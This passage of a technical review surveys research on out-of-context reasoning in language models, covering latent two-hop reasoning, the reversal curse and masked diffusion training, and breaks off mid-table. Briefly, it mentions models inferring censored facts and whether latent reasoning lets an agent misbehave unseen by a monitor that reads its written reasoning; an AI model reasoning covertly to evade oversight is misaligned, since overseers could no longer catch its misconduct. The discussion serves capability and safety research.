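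The comparison is more useful as evidence about when the inference happens. A finetuned model might have memorised some training documents and worked out the answer from them when asked. But if GPT-3.5 can't infer the answer with 200 documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling documents from its weights. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably learn the hidden value during finetuning.

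### What a replication would have to vary

Treutlein and colleagues write in their introduction that "absolute performance was unreliable". They thought the models of the time were unlikely to have this ability in safety-relevant situations, which would require much more complex reasoning. The models scored far enough above the baselines to show that they made the inference, but several features of the original experiments limit how far the result generalizes.

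Llama 3 was the only other model family tested, and only on the task where some documents could reveal a value almost directly. Locations or Functions would be a better test, because no single document gives the answer. A cleaner test of the effect of size would compare several models from the same family with the same training data. Mixed results from two Llama 3 models on one task can't establish a trend.

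OpenAI did not disclose its finetuning method, which could have caused the exaggerated coin biases. The Llama 3 runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The experiments therefore don't show whether training all the weights would give the same result. Future experiments could also vary the number of examples, since the researchers never tested how few would be enough.

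The complexity of the hidden value may matter most. In the original tasks, models did best with famous cities and simple functions, and much worse when they had to combine two functions or identify an unnamed pair. Real training data would also mix the relevant documents with many irrelevant ones. Treutlein and colleagues expect this could make the inference harder, though they note that more varied data might also help. A replication that used only well-known cities could leave open whether models can infer censored facts, even if it succeeded in every new model.

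## Combining two learned facts without writing out the steps, 2024 to 2026

In latent two-hop reasoning, the training documents state two facts, and the model has to combine them without writing out the steps. The best average score on such a test in 2023 was 9%, although the task looks easier than the one in *Connecting the Dots*, where no training document stated the hidden fact. Later results range from complete failure to 60% accuracy, and much of the difference depends on whether the model learned the facts in finetuning or pretraining.

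### Two new facts in separate documents

In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans finetuned four models on 693 chains of three names. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Hay, who links the two facts, is called the bridge entity.

For 450 of the chains, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question, answered once with the intermediate step and once without it, so that the model could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the data contained only the two facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop question for the test. Each fact and each answered question appeared in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 question-answer pairs.

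Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but they scored at chance when they could not. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues could also compare the loss on the correct city with the loss on a city taken from another question. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the models did not favor the correct city even slightly. The reversal experiments had produced the same kind of null result.

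The order in which a model stores facts probably doesn't explain the failure by itself. A transformer passes its input through a fixed series of layers. If the fact about Hay's birthplace is in an early layer and the fact about Russ's marriage is in a late one, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the city. But if facts landed in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50% rather than at chance. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama by training the marriages into the early layers and the birthplaces into later ones, and accuracy stayed at chance.

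They then added a loss term that rewarded Llama for representing "Hay" internally at the end of the phrase "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

### Two new facts in the same document

Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions without written steps when each training document stated both facts of a chain, one after the other. It also answered some without finetuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with those of ten other chains. Balesni and colleagues ran both tests only on Llama.

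The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. If a document reads "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing", the model trains to predict "Showing" with "Russ" already in its context. It can therefore learn a direct link from Russ to Showing without using Hay, as Balesni and colleagues themselves suggest. Adding a sentence or two about the couple's heights and hobbies between the facts made little difference. Mixing in facts about ten other couples reduced accuracy to chance, though the loss stayed slightly better than chance.

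### One new fact, one old fact, and a new title

In the first version of their study, Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models lack a general capability for latent multi-hop reasoning. They later added an experiment that contradicted this and retitled the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

In the added experiment, only the first fact was new to the model. The researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B on statements linking invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about those things, for instance who created her favourite language. The model had to recall the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from pretraining. Because the people were invented, no document could have contained the whole answer.

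Across 17 such datasets, the model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps, about a third of the roughly 65% it could have scored if it had always combined the facts it recalled. Performance was unreliable and varied widely between kinds of question, but the loss on correct answers was well below the loss on shuffled ones, which is hard to explain without some latent reasoning.

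With the new title, Balesni and colleagues concede that their original claim was too general. They still report that the same four models score at chance when they have to combine two new facts. But they no longer treat this failure as evidence of what models can do with knowledge in general, and they warn that artificial training setups can produce spurious failures. They also dropped a safety argument, close to the one Evans made in 2023, that weak latent reasoning might make AI agents easier to oversee. They now recommend testing directly whether a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning can catch the agent misbehaving.

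Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one old fact made such a difference. In preliminary tests, the difference did not come from the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the use of paraphrases.

### Structures learned in pretraining

The added experiment followed a design from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), which tested new facts as either the first or the second step of the reasoning. For the first, a model finetuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in John Doe's city. For the second, a model finetuned on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" had to name the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple.

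Feng and colleagues ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. Their main model was OLMo-7b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To find out where the useful copy of a fact was stored, they froze some of its 32 layers during finetuning, so those layers couldn't change. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer to the two-hop question.

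| Layers frozen | New fact used first | New fact used second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no finetuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model could combine a new fact with an old one whether the new fact came first or second. It recalled the new fact perfectly whichever group of layers was frozen, so ordinary finetuning must store the fact in several places. The model uses the copy in the early layers when the fact comes first and the copy in the late layers when it comes second. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measures how much information transformers can store. Its results are compatible with this explanation and support the hypothesis that a transformer must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions unless it writes out the steps.

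A model can use a stored copy of a fact only if other parts of the model can find and process it. Feng and colleagues call those parts extractive structures and propose that a model develops them in pretraining when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. If a model has learned that a man lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the statement that people in his city speak Japanese, it can lower its loss by learning to look up the first fact.

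This predicts that the order of the training data should matter. To test this, Feng and colleagues secretly assigned an animal to each city and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal was the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on facts and their implications in different orders, then finetuned them on "dax" facts about new people. All the models learned the training sentences equally well, but those that saw the facts first, or mixed with the implications, were much better at working out the new people's animals than those that saw all the implications first.

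In a second test, they added the weight change from the implication stage to a copy of the model that had learned different "dax" facts. The average rank of the animal that was correct under those facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. A control using the weight change from training on the implications alone reached only 8.38. The transferred weight change therefore contained something like a general procedure for getting from a person's city to its animal, along with some memorised answers.

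These results show that the ability exists, but not how often it would work in practice. Average rank is a lenient measure. The effect also often appeared only at certain learning rates, so Feng and colleagues focused on the rates where it was most reliable. They found the order and weight-transfer effects in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B as well.

### Facts the models had long known

Testing facts from pretraining avoids the artificial setup, but it makes memorisation and guessing harder to exclude. In their test of real facts, Balesni and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could state each of the two facts on its own. They dropped any question the model could still answer with the subject or the first relation removed, since that answer didn't depend on both steps. In the first version of the study, nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, typically scored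 0% on more than half of the question categories when they answered without written steps. Balesni and colleagues covered 19 models in the later version and noted that the gap between answers with and without written steps may be shrinking as models grow.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, created a new set of questions to reduce the remaining risk that models had memorised the answers, and published the results in *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent No-CoT Reasoning* (2025). One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Both facts are easy to find, but hardly anyone would have reason to write them down together, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. Knowing only one of the facts doesn't help much, because it leaves many possible elements.

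| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On questions that needed four facts, every model scored at or near chance. This is some evidence against guessing, because if the models got their high scores from the form of the final question alone, they should have beaten chance with four facts too. Guessing could account for much of GPT-4's 3.9% on three facts, but not much of Gemini 3 Pro's 34%.

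The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that had a count from 1 to 300 as filler after the question. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more tokens to compute over. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on questions that combined two facts and 18% on those that combined three. Google doesn't let users turn off this model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong.

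Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so a later release, even from the same developer, is not always better at this. The table can't isolate the effect of model size, because neither Anthropic nor Google discloses it, but it shows that the near-total failures of older models were not a permanent limit.

The steep fall from two facts to four fits the results of *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, in which Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch. The training data these models needed to answer without written steps grew exponentially with the number of facts to combine, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

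Greenblatt's results don't cover models released in 2026, and evidence from other recent models is limited to small ones. Shi's single-author preprint *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested four open models on questions such as who leads a given person's country of citizenship. Qwen3-8B, the newest, answered 52% correctly from its own knowledge. The older Qwen2.5 scored 54% at 7 billion parameters and 61% at 14 billion. These questions pair facts that often appear together in ordinary text, so the percentages can't be compared with Greenblatt's.

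### Why new facts behave differently

A model can fail on every pair of newly finetuned facts and still combine facts it has known since pretraining. Shi compared the two directly by finetuning models to replace a person's citizenship with a different country. Accuracy on two-hop questions was 30% with the new facts for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, compared with 51% to 54% with the original facts. At 14 billion parameters it was 38% compared with 61%, so the gap barely changed with size. Part of the gap may come from competition with the old citizenship, or from memorised answers to the original questions. Neither explanation applies to Balesni and colleagues' test, which uses invented people, and when Shi reran it, ordinary finetuning gave 17% for Llama and 11% for Qwen2.5-7B.

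Balesni and colleagues suggest that models fail because the bridge entity has two roles. When a model trains on "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to produce "Hay" as an answer. To find Hay's birthplace, it needs to use "Hay" as the starting point of another lookup, and the internal state that produces a name may not work for looking up a fact about it. Writing out the steps solves this because the model then reads the name as ordinary text. But this explanation alone would also predict failure on Nadia's favourite language, where the first fact was just as new.

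Experiments with small transformers suggest a possible reason why models can know two facts but fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on single facts about meaningless symbols, along with two-hop questions about some of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already been the second step in a training question. If the second fact had only appeared on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued. The first fact didn't need to have been the first step in a training question, although the model took longer to generalise if it hadn't.

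Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn during training. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which training never required them to do for a fact learned alone. When Zhang and colleagues made the model run the same layers twice, so that the second lookup could use the layers that already stored the fact, the model succeeded on all the kinds of two-hop question it had previously failed.

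This explanation fits the results of Balesni and colleagues well. "Hay was born in Showing" had never been used as a second step in training, whereas a model has probably had many occasions in pretraining to use a fact about Scala when the surrounding words only implied Scala. But the explanation doesn't fit Feng and colleagues' finding that a model could use a new fact about the mayor of Tokyo as the second step without any practice on that fact.

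Both results fit a simpler pattern, in which the model can use a new fact if the bridge entity linking it to the other fact is something the model already knows well, such as Tokyo or Scala. When both facts were new and the model failed, the bridge was an invented person called Hay. A model that has read about Tokyo in many contexts may represent it in much the same way whether it is the answer to one question or the start of another. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) offers some support for this. In its synthetic experiments, adding a trivial task in which the model maps each bridge entity to itself was enough to make two-hop reasoning work for facts the model had learned separately.

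Familiarity with the bridge evidently isn't enough for reliable performance, since Llama still answered only about 20% of the questions about invented people correctly. Shi examined the model's internal state at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", after finetuning had taught the model that Lena Hart was Japanese. In the middle layers, where the second lookup begins, this state was no closer to the model's representation of Japan than it had been before finetuning. For Qwen2.5-7B, replacing it with the original model's state on reading the word "Japan" raised accuracy on one form of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%. The second lookup was therefore working but receiving the wrong input.

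Shi then added a term to the training loss to correct this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d)$ is the state at layer $t$ after the description $d$ ("the country of citizenship of Lena Hart"), and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's state at the same layer after the name $o$ ("Japan") in a neutral sentence. The term is zero when the two match. Training with this term and a second one that keeps other people's citizenships unchanged raised Llama's score on Balesni and colleagues' invented people from 17% to 49%. Given the facts it could recall about the real entities, its maximum possible score was 67%. The training included no two-hop questions, so the model still had to carry out the second step itself.

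Models may not always process long-known facts one step at a time, as these explanations require. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that models answering multi-hop questions can recall knowledge from a later step directly, rather than working through the steps layer by layer. If so, part of the advantage of long-known facts may come from associations built up over many documents, which a few passes of finetuning would not create.

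The best test of these explanations would teach a model two new facts joined by a familiar entity, such as that an invented person lives in Tokyo and that an invented festival is held there. The model should fail if it needs practice with the second fact, but should often succeed if familiarity with the linking entity is enough. Feng and colleagues came close to this test with invented animals. Both the people's cities and the cities' animals were new, and the models did combine them. But the models had learned the animals only through two-step examples, so they had already practised what the test required.

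## Whether later autoregressive models still fail to reverse facts

Greenblatt tested models from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro on two-hop questions, and scores rose substantially. Nobody seems to have published a comparable series for reversal. The evidence on reversal in later models comes from two kinds of test, which measure different things.

Some researchers finetune a later model on new facts stated in one order, then ask for them in the reverse order. Others ask a deployed model about real people or texts. This is closer to what users experience, but the researchers don't know in which order the training text stated the facts.

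### Finetuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented celebrities

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the original finetuning experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They used Berglund and colleagues' two groups of invented celebrities. The training text put the name before the description for the first group and used both orders for the second. They then tested the model on descriptions from the first group.

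The model only had to assign the correct name a higher likelihood than three others, which the researchers picked at random from the dataset. It didn't have to write the name.

Before finetuning, the model scored near chance (25% on this test). Testing the model before finetuning matters more for later models than it did in 2023, because the invented facts are now public and could be in a newer model's pretraining data. After finetuning, the model scored near zero, because it always chose names from the second group, which it had learned to put at the end of sentences.

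A score that far below chance is a little hard to interpret, because even a model with a faint link from the description to the right name could score near zero if it had a stronger bias toward second-group names. For example, if half of the wrong names came from the second group, about one question in eight would have no second-group name among the options. A model that always chose a second-group name when there was one, and guessed otherwise, would score about 3%. The result shows that finetuning did not produce a usable reversal, but testing whether it produced any link at all would require comparing the correct name only with others from the first group.

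The same model did almost perfectly when the researchers put the whole dataset in its prompt. GPT-3 had passed a similar test in 2023, but its prompt contained only the statement it had to reverse and a few worked examples. Gemini had to find the relevant sentence among thousands and then reverse it. So a 2024 model was still better at reversing facts in its prompt than facts it had learned in training, even with a harder prompt test.

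### Letting a language model write the reversals

In a third condition, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model expand the training data before finetuning Gemini on it. They used one prompt to have the model list everything that follows from a single sentence, and included reversals among the prompt's examples. Given "trillips are taller than zax", the model should also write that zax are shorter than trillips. With another prompt, they gave the model the whole training set and had it work out what a particular document implies in combination with the rest. After finetuning on the original documents and these inferences, Gemini did about as well on the reverse questions as it had with the dataset in its prompt.

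This is also reversal augmentation, but it improves on the 2024 methods in two ways. The added sentences are ordinary English with the relation word adjusted, so they don't teach the model falsehoods such as a symphony composing a man. Nobody has to decide in advance which facts need reversing or where a name begins and ends, because a language model infers the reversed fact from the original in its prompt.

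Like the 2024 methods, this one supplies the reversed fact and doesn't teach the model to reverse new ones. Lampinen and colleagues similarly say that the reversal was always implicit in the data, and that the extra computation makes it explicit and therefore easier to use. But a developer who wants a model that answers questions in both directions may not care when the inference is made, as long as it's before the user asks.

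Results were less extreme on a second dataset of a hundred comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose whether glon are "less" or "more" dangerous than femp, so it did not need to retrieve a name. Prompting still did better than finetuning, but by a smaller margin, and finetuning on the expanded data again did better than finetuning on the original sentences.

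The smaller advantage is probably related to the nonsense words. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the invented celebrities' names with nonsense, performance with the dataset in the prompt fell considerably. Models' ability to reverse facts in their prompt therefore also has limits, at least when the prompt is long and the names are strange.

The study covers one model family. Lampinen and colleagues consider extrapolation reasonable because others had already documented both the finetuning failure and the success in context in several models, but they say future work should include newer reasoning models. Other work gives some support for this extrapolation. Lin and colleagues had found near-zero scores on open reverse questions in Llama-3 8B, and researchers developing new training methods in 2025 and 2026 used Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.5 as autoregressive baselines.

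### Facts that belong to a larger body of knowledge

Plain finetuning did produce some reversal in one case, which may matter more for ordinary use than the celebrity result. Lampinen and colleagues also finetuned Gemini on 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with the real words replaced by nonsense. The model reversed these facts at a rate above chance without any inferences added to the training data. It still did substantially worse than with the documents in its prompt or with the expanded training data.

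The test was hard to pass by matching words, because each wrong answer was true of something else in the dataset. If "gruds are rony" was correct, a wrong option might be "gruds are zept", where another animal was zept.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts let the model reach the answer indirectly. Suppose it trains on "birds include eagles" and has to judge the statement "eagles are a type of bird". If it has also trained on "eagles have wings", it can associate eagles with wings and wings with birds. It would then reach the right conclusion without reversing the original sentence.

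The invented celebrities offer no such route. Each one has a name and a description, and no other fact connects them.

The format of the documents may also have helped, since each article had between 4 and 20 sentences. If an article mentions eagles in one sentence and then begins another with "Birds include", the model is trained to predict "birds" with "eagles" already in its context, which is close to what the reverse question requires. Lampinen and colleagues don't propose this explanation, but they found that splitting the articles into single sentences sometimes made plain finetuning worse, as one would expect if links between sentences helped.

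The original experiments look like a worst case, because real facts mostly appear alongside other facts in documents longer than one sentence. It is less clear how much this helps with something like an obscure parent's name. There are only so many kinds of bird, and wings narrow them down, but hardly anything a model could learn about Mary Lee Pfeiffer would point to one particular actor unless a document mentioned them together.

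### Poems, birthdays and idioms

The best published figures on deployed models come from tests on Chinese poetry. Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for the line after or before it, a task they describe as simple for many people who went to high school in China. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the same protocol with 496 pairs of lines. One question was which line comes before "send down talent of every kind" in a poem Gong Zizhen wrote in 1839.

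"Large Language Diffusion Models" tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, and the paper's own LLaDA 8B. LLaDA is a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. None of the models was finetuned for the task.

| Model | Test | Next line | Previous line | Previous as a share of next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Allen-Zhu and Li | 33.0% | 2.1% | 6% |
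| GPT-4 | Allen-Zhu and Li | 66.5% | 7.3% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | Nie and colleagues | 82.7% | 34.3% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Nie and colleagues | 75.9% | 38.0% | 50% |
| LLaDA 8B | Nie and colleagues | 48.8% | 42.4% | 87% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 still show a large gap between the two directions. But GPT-4o gave the previous line of a poem about a third of the time, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4, and the reverse score rose by more points than the forward score. This would be the clearest sign of improvement between generations of one developer's models if the two tests were the same, but the prompts were worded differently and the poems may have differed too.

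Even a real improvement wouldn't show that GPT-4o had become better at reversing. Famous couplets appear in essays, commentaries and school exercises, and Chinese schools test pupils on missing lines in either position. An answer key that gives the second line and then asks for the first would teach a model the reverse direction, and a newer model trained on more Chinese text would have seen more such documents. Qwen2.5 is presumably far smaller than GPT-4o and still did slightly better in reverse, which fits the idea that data matters more than size but doesn't prove it.

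Nie and colleagues say that LLaDA "effectively breaks" the reversal curse and beats both other models in reverse by a large margin. I think the first claim is fair for this task if it means that LLaDA's forward and reverse scores are close. The second is too strong, because LLaDA's lead over Qwen2.5 is 4.4 points, or about 22 of 496 poems, which could easily be chance. Its 8.1-point lead over GPT-4o is more convincing.

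LLaDA's scores were also balanced partly because its forward score was 34 points below GPT-4o's. Nie and colleagues attribute the forward scores of the other two models to larger datasets and more computation. That is plausible, but it also means the table compares models that differ in nearly everything. A much cleaner comparison would have used the small autoregressive and diffusion models they had trained with the same architecture and data, but they report no poem scores for that pair.

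Allen-Zhu and Li tried other real material on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the results show how much the reverse score depends on what the material is:

- The gap that GPT-4 showed on *Pride and Prejudice* recurred in five other Jane Austen novels. For each of them, it gave the preceding sentence less than 1% of the time and the next sentence between 32% and 43% of the time.
- Asked for a celebrity's full name from a birth date, birthplace and occupation, GPT-4 was right 42% of the time. It could give the birth date from the name 99% of the time.
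- With one character missing from a four-character Chinese idiom, GPT-4 filled in the last character 91% of the time, the third 77%, the second 36% and the first 18%.

Very few people write out a sentence of *Emma* and then the one before it, but websites and almanacs list the famous people born on a given day, with the date first. I suspect this explains most of the difference between under 1% and 42%, although some of it must come from the task, because a full sentence is harder to reproduce than a name.

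The idioms are a useful test because GPT-4 had to fill in only one character. For "point at a deer and call it a horse", the prompt always included the other three of its four characters. GPT-4 did worse the earlier the gap was, so its accuracy depended on how much of the idiom came before the gap.

### What is known about newer frontier models

All the autoregressive models in these poem tests date from 2024 or earlier. Allen-Zhu and Li go somewhat further in the ICLR 2025 version of their paper. They say that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, still failed on 1 October 2024, and they print examples of both failing a reverse question. They also say that they have verified the "same counterexamples" in Gemini 2.0 and in Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and that future versions of the paper may include those findings.

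This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A counterexample shows only that a model got a particular question wrong, and the paper gives no scores for Gemini 2.0 or the Claude models that would show how often they fail. The paper also covers several tasks besides reversal and doesn't specify which counterexamples were reversals. Its sentence about the newer models comes right after questions like whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year.

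Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can't do this kind of search unless the training data already contain the facts in reverse. That exception makes the claim very hard to test on deployed models, because any success could be due to reversed text that only the developer could check for.

There seems to be no systematic retest of the celebrity questions on models from 2025 or 2026, and researchers have mostly kept citing the original results. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) cites GPT-4's scores of 79% and 33% as evidence that the failure "persists in real-world scenarios", almost two years after Berglund and colleagues measured them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a February 2026 survey by Song, Han and Goodman, still uses GPT-4 and Tom Cruise's mother to illustrate the problem.

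According to Song and colleagues, research on such failures usually starts when someone finds a simple question that a model gets badly wrong. Others then run larger evaluations to see how general the failure is. For the celebrity questions, the same paper reported both the simple question and the larger evaluation, which apparently nobody has repeated. The 33% figure is reasonable to cite as history, but it isn't evidence of whether a model released in 2026 has the same problem.

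### Why Tom Cruise's mother no longer makes a good test

A current model's ability to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is now very weak evidence that it can reverse facts.

When Berglund and colleagues chose this example, they suspected that few documents put the mother's name first. But their own paper prints the question "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" with its answer, as do discussions of the paper and the many later papers that use the same example. *Comprehension Without Competence*, for instance, goes through the steps a model would need to conclude that Tom is Mary Lee's son. Training on such text exposes a model to the fact in reverse, so each paper that uses the example this way makes later models slightly less likely to fail on it.

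A wrong answer is somewhat more informative, because the model would have failed despite all those documents. But the model could also be declining to discuss a private individual, or taking the name to refer to someone else.

The problem extends beyond the one famous example to the invented facts, since "Uriah Hawthorne" and *Abyssal Melodies* are also on the web. These facts therefore need a check like the one Lampinen and colleagues made before finetuning. Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing new people.

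A convincing retest with real people would use parents who haven't featured in a paper, preferably parents of minor celebrities with a different surname, so that the parent's name doesn't give the answer away. It would first confirm that the model can name the parent, then ask the reverse question in a separate conversation with web search turned off, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. Ideally it would include a model with public training data, so that the researchers could count how often each name comes first. That count would help most in distinguishing reversal from recall, and it wasn't possible in the 2023 celebrity experiment.

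### Finding the answer by writing it out

A further complication is that many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives them ways to answer a reverse question without recalling the fact in reverse.

In the documented case, GPT-4 found the verse before a given Bible verse by writing down the given verse's number and subtracting one. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that this works because web pages with Bible text have the number both before and after the verse. A model therefore sees both orders in training and can learn to go from the text to its number and from a number to its text. They suggest adding line numbers to other important documents for the same reason.

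Most facts have no verse numbers, but a model could guess and check instead. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it could list some famous men and recall each one's mother, which is a forward query, until it reaches Pfeiffer. Kitouni and colleagues' account uses Bayes' rule to describe the same search, which the model would carry out here one candidate at a time in visible text.

I don't know of a study that measures how often this works. Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that the checking is feasible, since their models could usually pick the right name from a list if they had learned the facts with the name first. The guessing looks harder. If the answer could be any of 1,000 celebrities and the model lists 50 of them roughly at random, it will include the right one only 5% of the time. A shared surname might cut the list to two or three people, but the surname of Tom Cruise's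 mother, Pfeiffer, is more likely to lead a model to the actress Michelle Pfeiffer than to him.

Guo and colleagues' failed attempt at written reasoning doesn't rule this out, because their worked examples started by recalling the training fact. A model that guesses can try a name without knowing that it's right.

An even simpler method for a poem, which people also use, is to recite it from the beginning and stop at the line in the question. Nie and colleagues told the models to output only the line itself, which discourages this, so the 34.3% for GPT-4o probably reflects direct recall. GPT-4o might do much better if it could recite first.

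None of this counts as out-of-context reasoning. That distinction doesn't matter to someone who just wants the previous line of a poem, but it does matter when comparing generations of models. If a reasoning model from 2026 scored 80% on the old celebrity questions, it could be because its training data had more reversed facts, because it was good at guessing and checking, or because it had learned to reverse facts from its weights. Running the same questions with and without written reasoning would at least separate guessing and checking from the other two explanations.

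## Training methods that restore reversal, 2025 to 2026

Lampinen and colleagues got Gemini to answer reverse questions by adding reversed facts to its training data. Other researchers have looked for methods that need few or no reversed facts. Some trained models to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next token. One group added sentences that are true by definition, and another redesigned how a model represents names.

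### Filling in hidden tokens

A masked diffusion model such as LLaDA, from Nie and colleagues, learns to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. For each training text, the procedure picks a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token with probability $t$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right],$$

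where $x_0$ is the original text, $x_t$ is the text with blanks, and $\mathrm{M}$ is the blank. Only hidden tokens count towards the loss, and the factor $1/t$ gives them more weight when there are few of them. To write a reply, LLaDA starts with nothing but blanks and predicts them all at once. It then blanks out its least probable predictions and tries those again, over several rounds.

Masked training on "Hawthorne composed Melodies" sometimes hides "Hawthorne" and leaves "Melodies" visible, so the model also practises predicting the name from the title. Researchers often explain the weaker reversal curse in masked models this way, and Kitouni and colleagues give a similar explanation in their factorization account.

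In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out a gap in this explanation. The training example, "BLANK composed Melodies", has the blank at the start, but the reverse question, "Melodies by BLANK", has it at the end. It isn't obvious why training on the first should help a model answer the second.

### Why practice in one position carries over to another

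Jeon and colleagues answer this for a model with a single attention layer. Attention determines how much the prediction at one position draws on each of the other positions. For a blank at position $i$, the model's score for a candidate word $A$ is

$$z_i(A) = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, Y_{A,x^k}.$$

Here $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $k$, and $Y_{A,B}$ is the evidence that a visible $B$ provides for $A$ as the missing word. (The predicted word comes first in the index, whereas Zhu and colleagues put it second.)

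Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes the attention shares depend on the distance between tokens but does not change $Y$. The evidence that "Melodies" provides for "Hawthorne" is therefore a single number, wherever the two words appear.

Hiding "Hawthorne" in training raises this number. With the four-token vocabulary from Zhu and colleagues' case, all scores at zero, a learning rate of 1 and equal attention to the three positions, the first step raises it by $\tfrac{1}{3}(1 - 0.25) = 0.25$. The model then uses the raised number to answer "Melodies by BLANK". Zhu and colleagues showed that the number stays at zero in next-token training.

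This helps only if the blank at the end of the question attends to "Melodies". Jeon and colleagues prove that under RoPE the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average. The correlation is at least 0.337 for tokens up to 50 positions apart, though the proof assumes something about the model's internal vectors that they call an idealization. The correlation is perfect under ALiBi, another position encoding, which only adds an amount to each score that depends on distance.

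They tested this on very simple strings. Each string had a lowercase letter, its uppercase partner and a row of zeros as filler. In training, the lowercase letter always came first, as in "d0D". In the reverse test, the uppercase letter came first and the model had to supply the lowercase one. These are the results for strings of ten characters:

| One-layer model | Accuracy in the trained order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
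|---|---|---|
| Masked, learned absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Masked, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Autoregressive | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The ranking matches the theory. Learned absolute positions mix position into each token's vector, so the evidence a letter provides depends on its position, and little of it carries over to other positions. With RoPE, reverse accuracy varied between 34% and 56% for strings of 10 to 40 characters, with no clear trend.

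The ALiBi score is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ignored order completely would do perfectly on these strings. Ignoring order would be a serious fault in real language, since Alice being Bob's mother doesn't make Bob the mother of Alice. Jeon and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover how a model learns which relation is the inverse of which, or when it would reverse facts that it shouldn't. They also warn against reading the table as a general ranking of position encodings.

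### Masked diffusion models with 7 and 8 billion parameters

Jeon and colleagues then finetuned five open models, including the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, on facts stated in one order. The data included the celebrity-parent pairs from *The Reversal Curse* and a set of facts called T-REx. The table gives exact-match accuracy on the reverse questions.

| Model | Type | Trained parent to child | Trained child to parent | T-REx |
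|---|---|---|---|---|
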